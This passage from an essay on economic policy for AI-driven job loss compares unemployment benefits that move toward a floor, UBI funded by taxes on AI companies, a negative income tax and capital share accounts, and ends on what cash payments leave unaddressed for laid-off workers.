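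The framework also suggests that if unemployment lasted for years, benefits should move toward a common floor instead of following people's old wages. Unemployment insurance would gradually become a basic income for people without work. If the floor were $20,000, the claims handler's offset would drop from 50% to 33%, which is still more than a $12,000 UBI would give her. Someone who had earned $30,000 would get a larger benefit than before.

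Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes long-term income support if AI permanently and greatly reduces the demand for labor, and suggests paying for a UBI with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Before that point, he favors measures to slow job losses, including wage insurance that would pay the full difference between a worker's old and new salaries. He expects fast growth to provide the tax base. Judging by the output table, growth would probably have to be very fast unless the government also took a much larger share of output. Like any tax on wealthy savers, these taxes would do little to hold down prices.

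Marinescu thinks taxing companies that profit from AI would also slow adoption, giving workers more time to find other jobs. But she worries that people who get rich from AI will later refuse to pay for everyone else's problems. That is a reason to agree on the taxes early, before anyone knows who the winners will be, even if the payments start later.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by Google DeepMind economists, compares a wider range of policies, eleven in all, for managing disruption from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human brain. It evaluates each policy's effect on welfare, how much control it gives people, how feasible it is, and whether it would still work if AI developed differently than expected. The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, whose essays "should not be read as Google's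 official view" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, rates 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labor. It recommends phasing policies in, with a negative income tax as the base. The ratings come from an automated system of AI agents, so they are weaker evidence than results from real programmes. Still, a negative income tax makes sense because it costs little while few people are out of work, grows automatically as more lose their jobs, and reaches people who have never had a job. Its main limitation, which a UBI shares, is that a $12,000 floor replaces only a fifth of a $60,000 wage.

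Another option is to give people shares in companies instead of cash. Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, explain that owning capital gives people more control than a UBI, which the government can cut or freeze. They also note that a lasting UBI is possible, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. Share accounts would take a long time to replace a wage. If the government put $1,000 a year into an account that earned 5% a year after inflation, the account would hold about $33,000 after 20 years and return about $1,650 a year, less than 3% of the claims handler's old salary. Anthropic recommends starting such accounts now because they grow slowly, and accepts that they can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon.

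### What a payment doesn't replace

Losing a job can harm people in ways that a payment doesn't fix, but not everyone who stops working suffers. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in many countries. Three things affect how people without paid work fare: whether they chose to stop, whether other activities, such as volunteering or hobbies, give them what work did, and their society, including its attitudes to work and its safety net. A UBI would strengthen the safety net, but laid-off workers haven't chosen to stop working.

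American cash trials provide little evidence that money alone makes up for this. Bourne writes that recipients worked less and had more leisure, but that there was little evidence of lasting gains in mental health. The trials mostly paid people with low incomes, whether or not they had lost a job, so the results can't show how much a UBI would help someone who had just lost their career to AI.
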